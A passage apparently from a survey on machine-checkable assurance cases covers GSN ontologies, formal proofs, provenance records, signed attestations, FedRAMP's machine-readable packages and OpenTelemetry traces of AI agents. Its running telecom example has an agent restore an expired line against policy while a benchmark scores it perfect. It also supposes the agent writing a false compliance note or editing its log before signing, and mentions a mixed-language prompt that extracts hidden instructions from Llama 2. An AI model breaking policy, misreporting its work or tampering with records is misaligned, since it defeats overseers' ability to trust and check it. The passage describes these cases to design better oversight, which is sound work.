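On the original diagram the query returns nothing, because G2 and G3 each have a solution. If an engineer realises that the scoring program never checked restorations and deletes the link from G3 to Sn2, the query returns G3. It could not have found the problem before the deletion, because it only tests whether a goal has a solution.

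SPARQL is better than OWL for finding gaps in an assurance case because a SPARQL query can show both what the graph contains and what it lacks. An OWL reasoner treats a missing triple as unknown, since somebody may not have entered it yet.

### How well OntoGSN works

Ontology designers often start from competency questions, which the finished ontology should be able to answer. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues wrote 15, five each for assurance engineers, domain experts and auditors, and turned them all into SPARQL queries. One query finds the solutions added more than 180 days ago, and another finds the goals that a given defeater affects.

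They also ran OOPS!, an online scanner for common ontology mistakes. It reported missing annotations and declarations, recursive definitions and classes without a type. They fixed the missing declarations and the recursion, but the untyped classes remain because of how their editing software handles SWRL. Finally, they loaded a sample case into the reasoner Pellet, which found no contradictions, and tested the rules in a second program, Drools.

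These tests show that OntoGSN is consistent and can answer the questions its designers chose, but not whether engineers who use it find more faults or keep their cases more current. The team consulted the group that maintains GSN. It also wrote a converter for Adelard's editor ASCE, so a company could keep drawing its argument in ASCE and use OntoGSN to query it.

The main limit, which Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues state, is that OntoGSN does not check the content of a claim's text. If somebody changed G3 to "the agent never restores a line on a Tuesday", every rule and query above would give the same result. The query about defeaters searches each defeater's text for the word "jailbreak" and then follows the links, so it misses a defeater that describes the same attack in other words.

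Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) write in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* that most tools automate the structure of an assurance case but cannot fully assess whether its argument makes sense. They instead use answer set programming, a kind of logic programming whose rules can have exceptions. Software can then test whether the top claim follows from the arguments and evidence, but somebody first has to express the claims as logic.

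A smaller step is to link the argument to a second ontology that describes its subject. *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) tried this for language models that must withstand malicious prompts. One graph holds attacks, defences and measured success rates, and the other holds the claims about robustness. An entry in the first graph might record that prompts with a certain mix of Chinese and English characters extract the hidden instructions from a Llama 2 model half the time. A query can then fetch the current rate for the claim that depends on it. This was early work with toy examples, and the researchers still had to formalise the arguments and the ontology by hand.

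### Generating the argument from a database

OntoGSN starts from an argument that somebody has already written. If a company keeps its evidence in a triplestore, a database of triples, software could write much of the argument instead. *RACK* (Moitra, Cuddihy and colleagues, 2023) describes a triplestore for curating assurance evidence. *Assurance Case Synthesis from a Curated Semantic Triplestore* (Paul and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, adds argument patterns. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues explain that the framework fills in these patterns using ontologies about the system's domain.

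The phone company could use this to extend its template "The agent complies with rule R". The triplestore would hold the policy rules, the test runs and a link from each test to the rule it tests, so a program could produce each claim and also attach the evidence for it.

This could have prevented the mistake in the telecom case. An accurate database would link the benchmark score only to the rule about hand-overs. The pattern would then find no test of the rule about expired lines and leave that claim unsupported. But this works only if whoever enters the score records what it measures. If they link it to the policy as a whole, the program will generate the faulty argument for every rule.

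Filling such a database is a large job. *Continuous Safety & Security Evidence Generation, Curation and Assurance Case Construction* (Shankar, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses software called the Evidential Tool Bus to collect evidence from many analysis tools and organise it for certification.

### Proofs inside an assurance case

A formal proof needs a mathematical model of the system and a formula that expresses the requirement. A program then shows that the model satisfies the formula. The program may be a prover, which checks a chain of logical steps, or a model checker, which explores the states that the model can reach.

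Isabelle/SACM extends the Isabelle prover so that engineers can write an assurance case in the same document as the proofs. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) describes the commands it adds for SACM's claims, inferences and evidence. The text of a claim can be ordinary English with links to theorems and definitions. Isabelle checks each link as the engineer types, and reports an error if the target does not exist or has the wrong type, for instance if an inference leads to an artifact where SACM requires a claim. If a change to the model breaks a proof, the evidence that cites the proof also fails, and so does anything that cites that evidence.

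The team tested this on Tokeneer, a system that guards the door to a secure room and has served for years as a benchmark for formal methods. It reads a visitor's card, checks a fingerprint if necessary and unlocks the door. Tokeneer has six security requirements. The first is that the latch may be unlocked only for a user with valid credentials, or for an administrator with the role of guard. The original developers had argued for the requirements only semi-formally. Foster and colleagues rebuilt the specification in Isabelle, with 60 state variables and 38 main operations, and proved the first requirement in three steps:

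1. They proved a set of invariants, which are conditions that no operation can break. One is that when the system is about to let a user in, either the card holds a valid authorisation certificate or the user's fingerprint has matched.
2. They calculated every condition under which one step can take the latch from locked to unlocked. There are two: an approved user has just removed the card, or an administrator has given the override command.
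3. They combined these conditions with the invariants and derived the requirement.

The original specification's developers knowingly left out some of the necessary invariants because adding them would take too long. Foster and colleagues could complete the work partly because provers had become much better at finding proofs automatically.

They also proved that an alarm sounds if the door stays open too long and that only a logged-in administrator can change the configuration. They could not prove that the door unlocks only when the time is close to the user's permitted hours. The original formula for this requirement covers an operation during which the system's internal clock does not change, so any condition on the time that holds at the start trivially holds at the end. A useful proof would have to include the operation that reads the clock.

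### Turning requirements into formulas

Writing such formulas normally takes an expert. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate much of the work for robot software modelled in RoboChart, the graphical language that the ACCESS project also used. Their process has four steps:

1. An engineer rewrites a requirement by filling in one of nine templates in a tool called Kapture.
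2. A program converts the completed template into a formal assertion.
3. Other software translates the robot model into the language of a checker and runs the check.
4. A program reads the result, finds the claim that it bears on, and replaces the old evidence for that claim in the SACM model.

They use FDR for CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), which describes a system by the events it can perform and their order. They use PRISM for PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which can express requirements such as "the probability of ever reaching this state is below 0.5". They use Isabelle for checks that a model checker cannot handle.

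Take a robot that searches for dangerous gas and has to drop a flag when it finds some. In the robot's model, `stop` is the event that reports a find. The engineer fills in the template as "When `stop` occurs, `flag` shall also be seen", and the program produces a CSP specification, here with shortened names:

```
Spec = CHAOS(Events) [| {| stop |} |> (RUN({| stop |}) /\ flag -> Spec)
```

`CHAOS(Events)` allows any events until `stop` occurs. After that, only further `stop` events may occur until `flag` does, and then the specification starts again. FDR checks that the specification allows every sequence of events that the robot model can produce.

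The formula is weaker than the English requirement, because a robot that finds gas and then does nothing has produced only permitted events and so passes without dropping a flag. Yan and colleagues say that a closely related template does not force the required event to occur, and they plan to add stricter checks. In the meantime, a separate check for deadlock, a state in which the software can do nothing further, would catch a robot that freezes.

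PRISM's example is a robot that carries mail between eight offices. Its battery holds 20 units, each move uses one, and the charging station adds four at a time. One requirement is that the robot's chance of running flat at any given office is below one half:

$$P_{<0.5}\,[\,\mathbf{F}\,(p = x \wedge c = 0)\,]$$

Here *p* is the robot's position, *c* is its remaining charge, and **F** means "at some time". PRISM checked the formula with *x* set to each of the eight offices, on a model with 643,972 states. Each check took 40 to 44 seconds, and the formula was true for every office. The main claim in this assurance case is that the robot delivers the mail, but these results alone do not rule out a robot that almost always runs flat somewhere, because eight probabilities that are each below one half can add up to near certainty.

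Yan and colleagues applied the process to four systems, with twelve assertions in all:

| System | One of its requirements | Checker | Assertions | Time for the automated conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail robot | The chance of running flat at any given office is below 0.5 | PRISM | 3 | 0.10 s |
| Painting robot | The high-voltage setting goes to zero when the power supply is off | FDR | 4 | 0.36 s |
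| Underwater vehicle | The safety controller never deadlocks | Isabelle | 1 | 0.67 s |
| Maintenance robot | The software answers each request for a camera image | FDR | 4 | 0.18 s |

The times cover steps 2 and 4 but not the checking itself. Checking the underwater vehicle required Isabelle because its model contains real-valued quantities, which FDR could not handle directly. For models where experts had already written assertions by hand, the generated assertions gave the same results. All four models are small (the largest has 25 states and 35 transitions in its diagrams), and the team has not yet tried the process at industrial scale.

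### What people still have to do

Filling in a template took five to ten minutes per requirement. The engineer has to choose the right template, find the exact name of each event in the model, and know which events are inputs and which are outputs.

The templates save little time on a first pass. Yan and colleagues estimate that writing an assertion by hand takes three to ten minutes and updating the evidence another one or two, so an expert would need about the same time without the templates. The templates mainly help engineers who do not know CSP and reduce the risk of subtle errors. They also save time when the robot's software changes, because the completed templates often remain usable and the rest of the process runs automatically. Yan and colleagues suggest building the process into robots that adapt their own software, so that an adaptation goes ahead only if it does not compromise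 safety.

When a check fails, the assurance case records the failure but not the reason. An engineer has to open the checker, study the sequence of events that broke the rule, and decide whether the fault is in the model, the requirement or the template. For the underwater vehicle, someone also had to match Isabelle's result to its claim and add it to the case by hand.

Yan and colleagues suggest that language models could help translate requirements into assertions. That would save the five to ten minutes, but somebody would still need to confirm that the formula has the same meaning as the requirement. The gas robot example shows how easily the two can differ.

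### A proof about the model

The main objection to formal proof is that it establishes properties of a model, while the assurance case is about the real system. The model may omit something important, the formula may not capture what the requirement meant, and the finished software may differ from both.

Tokeneer illustrates the problem. Its original developers refined the specification into a more detailed design and then wrote the program, but the proofs by Foster and colleagues cover only the specification. Other researchers had already found defects in the program by testing it beyond the expected operating conditions. A proof about the specification would not have revealed these defects. Foster and colleagues regard them, perhaps rightly, as design problems that a change could fix, such as putting fingerprint readers on both sides of the door.

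Proponents accept the objection and conclude that proofs belong inside assurance cases. Wei and colleagues write in the ACCESS paper that proving properties of a model is never enough to assure a system, and that the case puts the proof in context. Foster and colleagues adapt an argument pattern that divides "the system meets requirement R" into three claims:

- the model matches the system
- the formula correctly expresses R
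- the model satisfies the formula

A prover can establish the third. People have to review the first two, as the guidance on formal methods for aviation software also requires.

This reply seems right, but it makes the gap visible without closing it. In the Tokeneer case, the claim that the first requirement's formula is valid is declared "assumed", and a review elsewhere has to support it. A hurried team could skip that review and still show an assessor a file full of machine-checked theorems.

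Ontologies can help when a formula does not express its requirement, as with the clock that stands still. A reviewer who finds the mismatch can mark the assumption as invalid, and a rule like OntoGSN's would then invalidate the step that depends on it. Isabelle alone would report no error, because the proof is still valid.

The objection is strongest for AI agents. Yan and colleagues assume that engineers have a mathematically precise model of the software, but nobody has a RoboChart model of how an agent such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet chooses its next tool call. Huang's formula doesn't need such a model, but it covers only one recorded run at a time.

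The phone company could instead prove a property of the ordinary software around the agent, such as a gate that blocks attempts to restore a line once a record has shown that the contract ended. The gate is a small program, so engineers could model it completely. If every call to `resume_line` has to pass through the gate, a proof that it works would cover every conversation, whatever the language model does. That would support G3 far better than more test runs. G1 would still depend on A1, because the gate would read the same billing record as the agent.

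## Signed records of where evidence came from

The proof about the gate supports G3 only if the program the company proved correct is the one now running. If somebody has edited the gate since then, the proof is still valid, but for a program no longer in use. Test results have the same problem. An assessor can judge an argument's reasoning by reading it, but for a test run the assessor has only a file containing a score, and must trust the company about which agent produced it.

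On this view, the evidence is often the weakest part of an assurance case, so each item should carry a record of its origin that software can check. The record is useful whether the argument is in GSN, SACM or a Word document, so nobody has to agree on a notation first. Test software can write much of the record automatically while the tests run. SACM can store the same information but, as noted earlier, cannot guarantee that it is accurate.

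### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's technical standards, has a general model for provenance called PROV. Moreau and Missier edited its core document, *PROV-DM* (2013). The documentation of prov, a Python library for the model, explains its three basic kinds of element:

- An entity is a thing, such as a file, a dataset or a report.
- An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities, as a test run does.
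- An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

Named relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity `used` an entity, an entity `wasGeneratedBy` an activity, and an activity `wasAssociatedWith` an agent. Here is an illustrative record of the telecom test run in PROV-N, the model's human-readable notation. Each dash marks an omitted optional detail, such as a time.

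```
entity(deployment)            activity(run-b183c7f2)
entity(trace)                 activity(scoring)
entity(scoringProgram)        agent(phoneAgent)
entity(score)                 agent(customerModel)
                              agent(testTeam)

used(run-b183c7f2, deployment, -)
wasGeneratedBy(trace, run-b183c7f2, -)
wasAssociatedWith(run-b183c7f2, phoneAgent, -)
wasAssociatedWith(run-b183c7f2, customerModel, -)
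actedOnBehalfOf(phoneAgent, testTeam)

used(scoring, trace, -)
used(scoring, scoringProgram, -)
wasGeneratedBy(score, scoring, -)
wasAssociatedWith(scoring, testTeam, -)
```

The relations point from results back to causes, so software can start at the score and work back to the scoring program, the trace, the run and the deployment. An engineer who followed this path and opened the scoring program would find that it required only the hand-over to a human colleague. A link to the score alone would not lead to the program. The record does not flag the problem, so somebody still has to read the program to find it.

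According to Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing documents and data, PROV is also available as an OWL ontology. A company could therefore keep its PROV records in the same database as an OntoGSN argument and use one query to find which goals depend on scores from a retired deployment.

### Two meanings of "agent"

"Agent" has a wider meaning in PROV than in "AI agent". The phone company, the engineer who started the test and a short script can all be PROV agents, because each can bear some responsibility for what happened. The three PROV agents in the record above are the AI agent, the language model that plays the customer, and the test team. The prompt, the policy and the other files that make up the deployment are entities. The system under test therefore appears twice, as the files that the run used and as the AI agent that acted.

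The PROV relation `actedOnBehalfOf` matters here because it connects an AI agent to people who are answerable to a regulator. Listing the AI agent as a PROV agent does not make the AI agent itself answerable.

### Prompts, model calls and tools

PROV has no specific terms for prompts or model calls, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. The team, from Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories in the United States, notes that some software for building AI agents already records prompts and responses, but usually separately from the records of the surrounding work. An engineer can then see an agent's faulty answer, but not where its input came from or which later steps relied on it.

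| PROV-AGENT term | Kind of PROV element | Example from the telecom run |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | Agent | The customer-service agent |
| AIModel | Entity | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its settings |
| Prompt | Entity | The text sent to the model, including the record of line L1002 |
| AIModelInvocation | Activity | The model call that led to step 28 |
| ResponseData | Entity | The model's answer, which requests `resume_line` |
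| AgentTool | Activity | The execution of `resume_line` |

Each model call `used` a prompt and a model, and generated a response. The `wasInformedBy` relation connects a tool's execution to the model calls that led to it. Starting from the restored line, software could find the model call that led to the restoration, retrieve its prompt, and show whether the prompt included the contract's end date.

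Souza and colleagues built this into Flowcept, an open-source program for recording provenance. A programmer adds a one-line marker to each tool and a wrapper around the model, and Flowcept records the inputs, outputs and links as the work proceeds.

Their case study is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors collect data on each layer. A physics model then predicts the consequences of possible settings for the next layers, another program scores the options, and an AI agent running on GPT-4o picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one bad choice may spoil everything printed after it. The team describes five questions that the records can answer:

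- Which inputs led to a decision, all the way back to the first sensor data?
- What options and scores did the AI agent have at layer 2, and what reasons did it give?
- What prompt and response were behind a surprising decision?
- Which later steps did a decision influence?
- Where did faulty data originate, and how far did it spread?

The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the team used a workflow that imitates the real one. They showed that the records can be used to answer such questions, but did not measure how many errors engineers find this way. Answers to the second question also need caution, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its choice.

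The bigger gap for an assurance case is that the software stored too little about agents, models and tools. It kept the name, provider and settings of the model behind each call, but only an ID and a name for the AI agent itself. PROV-AGENT can store the versions of models and tools, but this first implementation did not record them. With records like these, the phone company could not tell whether somebody had edited a tool between two runs.

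### An attestation, field by field

A PROV record is ordinary data, so anyone who can write to its database can change it. Software suppliers have a similar problem, because customers need to know that the program they download is the one the supplier built and tested. Many suppliers now use signed attestations, often in the format defined by in-toto, an open-source framework for securing the steps between source code and finished software.

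Xygeni's *Attestation format*, the documentation of a security tool, describes three layers. The predicate holds the actual content, the statement ties that content to a particular item, and the envelope carries the signature. The statement for a telecom test result could look like this, with shortened hashes and with plain names where in-toto uses web addresses:

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
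  "subject": [{
    "name": "telecom-deployment.json",
    "digest": {"sha256": "4f1c..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "telecom test result v1",
  "predicate": {
    "run": "b183c7f2",
    "score": 1.0,
    "trace": {"sha256": "a92e..."},
    "scoringProgram": {"sha256": "07bd..."}
  }
}
```

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the fields. `_type` identifies the version of the format. `subject` lists the items that the statement is about, each with a digest, which is its cryptographic hash. Here the subject is a manifest, a file that lists the model, prompt, policy, tools and permissions of one deployment. `predicateType` identifies the kind of content that follows, so that a program knows how to read it, and `predicate` holds that content.

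Anyone can define a new predicate type, and in-toto's maintainers have vetted a set of them for common uses. According to in-toto's documentation, its library for the Go programming language rejects a statement that lacks a subject, a digest, a predicate type or a predicate. These checks do not test whether the predicate is true or even sensible. A proposal called Formal Safety Assertions also ties claims to hashes.

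### Rejecting a result for another model

Suppose the company replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a newer model and changes nothing else. One line of the manifest is now different, so its hash changes from `4f1c...` to, say, `c3d8...`. A verifier, the program that decides whether to accept the old test result, would work through these steps:

1. It checks the signature with the test team's public key. The signature is valid, because nobody has altered the statement.
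2. It checks that the predicate type is one that it accepts for test results. This is fine too.
3. It computes the hash of the manifest now in service and looks for it among the subject's digests. The statement has only `4f1c...`, so the verifier rejects the result.

A verifier whose code appears on Docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust software, makes the comparison in step 3 by checking whether two SHA-256 hashes match exactly. If the company connects the verifier to its assurance case, G3 loses its support until somebody tests the new deployment.

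Requiring an exact match is strict, because even correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would change the hash. The verifier cannot determine whether a change matters, so the company would have to run the tests again or use the substitution step in CAE to argue that the two deployments are equivalent.

When a developer hosts a model, a company that uses it can hash only the model's name in the manifest, not the model itself. If the developer changed the model but kept the name, the hash would stay the same and the verifier would accept an outdated result. Preventing this would require an attestation from the developer.

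### How hard a record is to forge

The value of an attestation also depends on who could have produced it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of requirements that deals with this for software builds, the process of turning source code into a program. Legit Security's *SLSA Provenance Blog Series, Part 1* lists SLSA provenance as one of the predicate types that in-toto recognises. The levels for builds are cumulative:

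| SLSA build level | What it requires | A similar arrangement for the telecom test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build happened | The test team writes down which deployment it tested |
| 2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | A shared test service signs each result |
| 3 | A service that isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | The test service also keeps its key away from the AI agent and the test scripts |

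SLSA does not cover tests of AI agents, so the last column is only an analogy. An engineer in a hurry could type in the wrong deployment at level 1, while at level 3 someone would have to break into the test service to produce a false record.

### OSCAL and FedRAMP

The largest official attempt to make assurance evidence machine-readable is probably the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, developed it with the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services for federal agencies.

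A control is a security requirement, such as disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals. OSCAL has formats for catalogues of controls, for the security plan in which a supplier describes how its system meets them, and for assessment plans and results. In assurance-case terms, the security plan holds claims and the assessment results hold evidence. OSCAL has no direct counterpart to a GSN strategy, in which an author explains why the evidence is enough.

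NIST released OSCAL 1.0.0 in 2021, and FedRAMP received the first submissions in the format a year later, but suppliers mostly ignored it. In a January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP reported that it had processed more than 100 authorisations in 2025 under Rev5, its older process, and that none had used OSCAL. None of the formal participants in the first pilot of its new process, 20x, had chosen OSCAL either, although the pilot required machine-readable material.

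Speakers from the OSCAL Foundation, an industry group, said at a NIST workshop that the most common complaint about OSCAL is its complexity (OSCAL Foundation, 2026). People like its flexibility, but this also lets two companies encode the same plan in different ways. There are few tools to help, and a typical security plan is a Word document of about 300 pages. The group suggests converting the plan in stages, first copying the text as it stands and later dividing it into components. The group's slides, *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (OSCAL Foundation, 2026), leave assessment plans and results, which hold the actual evidence, for a later phase that depends on demand.

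FedRAMP's January proposal would have made machine-readable packages compulsory for Rev5 suppliers from 30 September 2026, and would have revoked the certifications of those still not complying a year later. Most public comments raised deep concerns. *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (FedRAMP, 2026) cut the plan back and moved the deadlines into 2027. Only suppliers in Class D, the highest security class, would need to provide complete machine-readable data. Others could provide most of their material as semi-structured text. The change affected more than 500 services. FedRAMP also declined to build conversion tools, which it said would require at least three to five times its budget.

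The final rules came out in June 2026, and suppliers have been able to adopt them since 4 July. They become mandatory on 1 January 2027, although FedRAMP (2026) gives existing Rev5 suppliers until their first independent assessment after that date. Where a rule has a schema (a machine-readable template for a file), the supplier must provide a JSON file that fits it. FedRAMP wrote these schemas itself and deliberately kept them lightweight. But it requires government agencies' tools to read and write both OSCAL and JSON. The rules are also in JSON, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that only this version is authoritative.

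The main file in a supplier's package is the Security Decision Record. *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together*, by the assessment firm Schellman, describes it as a continuously maintained record with an entry for every applicable rule and control, in both JSON and human-readable form. The supplier must verify the whole package within the seven days before applying, and remains accountable for its accuracy even if a contractor or a tool supplied the information.

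The new process is just starting. The main classes of 20x opened to applicants on 31 August 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that in early November Perplexity, an AI company, became the first to get a full 20x certification at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level. A week later, FedRAMP's public marketplace began to show descriptions of individual services taken from suppliers' packages, a modest example of software reading the files. FedRAMP has made more progress with its own small schemas than it did with OSCAL, which can express much more.

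A program can use a schema to confirm that a package has an entry for every control, but not that the entries are true or adequate. Finding a gap also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that federal reviewers complained in 2024 about a lack of proper security documentation for a large Microsoft cloud product, and that FedRAMP authorised it anyway. Better formatting would have made little difference, because the reviewers already knew documentation was missing.

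### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on an attestation verifies only a few facts. If nobody has stolen the key, then its holder signed this statement, the statement is about the item with this hash, and nobody has altered the statement or the item since. Supporters of attestations sometimes promise more than this. The documentation of DevGuard, a software security tool, promises decisions based on "verifiable facts, not assumptions", and contrasts verifying a signature with knowing that a build is safe because you talked to its developer.

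A signed record rules out an edited score, a result from another deployment, and a dispute over who ran the test. But it does not establish that the test was sound or that the result is relevant to the claim. The benchmark score for run b183c7f2 could have a valid signature and still not support G3.

Two validly signed statements can support opposite conclusions. The test team could sign a statement that the run earned full marks, and Huang could sign another that the same trace contains a forbidden restoration. Both statements would be accurate, and a verifier that checks only signatures and hashes would accept both. Someone has to decide which statement bears on G3, and that decision belongs in the argument.

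Signatures also do not show whether any records are missing. A dishonest company could leave out the 30 recordings in which Huang's checker found a forbidden restoration and sign all the others, and every signature would be valid. Omissions are harder to hide if the company signs a list of all planned runs before the first one starts, because an assessor can then see which results are missing.

### When an AI agent produces the evidence

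AI agents can write reports on their own work. Suppose the telecom agent hands the customer over at step 37 and adds a false note that all its actions complied with company policy. If the company's software signs the note automatically, the signature proves that the note is unaltered, but not that it is true.

FedRAMP's January proposal defined "deterministic telemetry" as verifiable data that comes directly from an authoritative source and records a reproducible observation of a system's state, configuration or behaviour. The output of generative AI does not qualify. In its March notice, FedRAMP said it would strongly encourage such telemetry in Classes C and D, but not require it.

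A billing system log entry showing that L1002 came back into service would probably count as telemetry, and the agent's note would not. A trace contains both kinds of material. The entry for the call to `resume_line` is an observation of what the agent did, even though a language model chose the call. Anything the agent wrote about why it made the call, or whether the call was allowed, is only model output.

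If the AI agent can edit the log before the software signs it, or can use the signing key, it can produce a false record with a valid signature, whether by mistake or on purpose. The company should use the safeguard in SLSA's level 3 and put the recorder and the key in separate software between the agent and the billing system, where the agent can access neither.

When a company has one AI agent test or grade another, the PROV record should list the grader as an agent associated with the scoring. An assessor then knows that the score is a model's judgement and can ask for a second opinion. A rule check like Huang's requires less trust, because anyone with the trace can run the formula again and get the same answer. The company should therefore sign and keep the trace as well as the score. With the trace, an assessor can use a rule devised after the test was run to find problems that the score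 of 1.0 does not show, such as the restoration at step 28.

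## Recorded agent actions as evidence

Anyone with a signed trace of run b183c7f2 can check whether the agent restored an expired line. People who test AI agents want to build the assurance case around such checks, stating each claim about an agent as a claim about its traces so that software can compare every run with the claim. One run can refute the claim that an agent never does something, but a run in which the agent complies confirms the claim only for that conversation, so support builds up slowly.

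The best argument for using recorded actions as evidence is that engineers have few other ways to find out what an agent will do. They have no mathematical model of how it chooses its next tool call, but they can record everything it does, and the recording contains far more information than a benchmark score.

### What a trace has to record

The nearest thing to a shared format for these recordings comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use to record what their software does. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation by a set of named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating and invoking an AI agent, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines them for calls to models and tools. Step 28 of the telecom run could look like this (an illustration):

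```
span: execute_tool resume_line
  gen_ai.operation.name         execute_tool
  gen_ai.tool.name              resume_line
  gen_ai.tool.call.id           call_28
  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments    {"line_id": "L1002"}      opt-in
  gen_ai.tool.call.result       {"status": "resumed"}     opt-in
```

The last two attributes are off by default because they may contain sensitive information. Without them, the span shows that the agent restored a line but not which one. The span for the look-up at steps 9 and 10 would also lack the contract's end date.

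Huang proves that if two runs leave the same record and only one of them breaks a rule, no checker using only that record can classify both correctly. A company that keeps the default settings has this problem, because an agent that restores an expired line and an agent that restores a line after the customer pays an overdue bill can leave identical spans.

| What an assessor needs to know | OpenTelemetry attribute | In the default record? |
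|---|---|---|
| Which tool ran | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Yes |
| Which line the agent restored | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | No |
| What the look-up returned | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
| Which conversation the call belongs to | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | If available |
| Which model answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes |
| Which version of the agent was running | `gen_ai.agent.version` | If available |
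| What instructions the agent had | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
| Which tools the agent could use | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | No |

An OpenTelemetry trace often covers a single request, so one customer's call may produce several traces, which the conversation ID links. The look-up and the restoration are 18 steps apart, and a program has to join the traces to find both. The version attribute is free text, so the phone company could fill it with the hash of its deployment manifest, which would connect each run to the attestations described earlier.

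For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing prompts and results separately, under their own access controls, and keeping only a reference to them on the span. This suits an assurance case well, since an assessor can get access to the content without every engineer being able to read customers' conversations. But the April 2026 text still lists a shared format for these references as future work.

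Companies also tend to keep only a sample of their traces. The software chooses which spans to keep using attributes available when a span starts, such as the model's name (Holloran, 2026, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*). A sample is enough for measuring speed or cost, but a claim that an agent never does something needs evidence from every run. OpenTelemetry recommends that any function a company adds for uploading content run whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so a company can sample its spans and still have the full content.

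The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository, created in May (OpenTelemetry, 2026). In December, Holloran reported that everything in it still had the status "Development", so names can change. Developers are using the conventions anyway. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform in October, as a public beta.

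AI agents may soon write much of the recording software too. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents adds recording to other developers' frameworks. A program called Weaver checks the resulting spans against the conventions, and engineers review the code. This kind of check can find a badly formed span, but it can't detect a tool call that produces no span.

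### Policy Cards

A checker needs to know what the agent is allowed to do as well as what it did. Companies usually scatter this information across contracts, risk registers and process documents. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes collecting it in one JSON file for each deployment. The file's ten sections include the policy's scope, the rules, the events to log, performance targets, and links to regulations such as the EU AI Act.

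Each rule names a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, which is to allow the action, deny it or require escalation to a person. The expired-line rule could look like this (again an illustration):

```
{
  "id": "AR-LINE-DENY-EXPIRED",
  "subject": "agent",
  "action": "resume_line",
  "resource": "line",
  "condition": "contract_ended == true",
  "effect": "deny",
  "evidence_required": ["line_id", "contract_end_date"]
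}
```

The last field lists what the software must log whenever the rule applies, so the rule specifies its own evidence. If the phone company adopted this rule, it would have to record the two items that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

Mavračić's fullest example is a card for a bank's payments agent. The agent may pay up to £2,000 to an existing payee if the customer has passed identity checks and the risk score is below 0.70. A higher risk score or a first payment of £1,000 or more to a new payee must be escalated. The payment is denied if an identity check fails or there is a match on a sanctions list. The card also sets a 1% target for the share of payment attempts that break the policy, and lists events that trigger an immediate review regardless of that rate, such as a transfer without an identity check.

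Mavračić describes a cycle called Declare, Do, Audit. Before deployment, a validator checks the card, and the company stores the card's version and hash. While the agent works, a gateway applies the rules and logs each decision. Afterwards, software replays the log and compares it with the card.

Besides checking the format, the validator rejects, for example, a card that expires before it takes effect or one whose rules require evidence that the logging section does not collect. But it treats each condition as text, so it cannot find gaps between rules. None of the three payment rules that Mavračić prints covers a £2,500 payment to an existing payee with a low risk score. Another rule may cover it, or the gateway may have a default, but the validator would accept the card either way.

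The card also doesn't specify where the value of `contract_ended` comes from. The gateway could query the billing system when the agent tries to restore a line, or it could use whatever the agent has already read. An agent that never looks up the record would fail under the first rule but pass under the second.

Mavračić intends agents to read their own cards. This may help, but the telecom agent broke a policy it had been given, so the gateway is more important. The examples show that the format can express rules from banking, medicine and defence, but they do not measure how well any gateway enforces those rules.

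Some requirements cannot become rules of this kind. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, suggests checking a requirement while the agent runs only if the necessary facts are available before the action, the rule is precise, and a later review would come too late. For a purchasing agent, Koch would enforce human approval of orders above €5,000 while the agent runs, but would leave the fairness of supplier rankings to design, audits and human review. Koch also suggests specifying the evidence each control produces and the person responsible for it. Koch offers this as a design method and has not tested it. The expired-line rule fits the first two conditions well but the third less well, since the company can still suspend the line again after a later review.

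### A rule over a whole run

A rule in a Policy Card looks at one action at a time, whereas many policies depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. Huang therefore states requirements as formulas over the whole run. The formula for the expired-line rule, given earlier, looks like this with Huang's e(ℓ) spelled out as "ended":

$$\varphi_7 = \mathbf{G}\,\forall \ell\,\bigl(\mathrm{ended}(\ell) \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg \mathrm{Exec}(\mathrm{resume}(\ell))\bigr)$$

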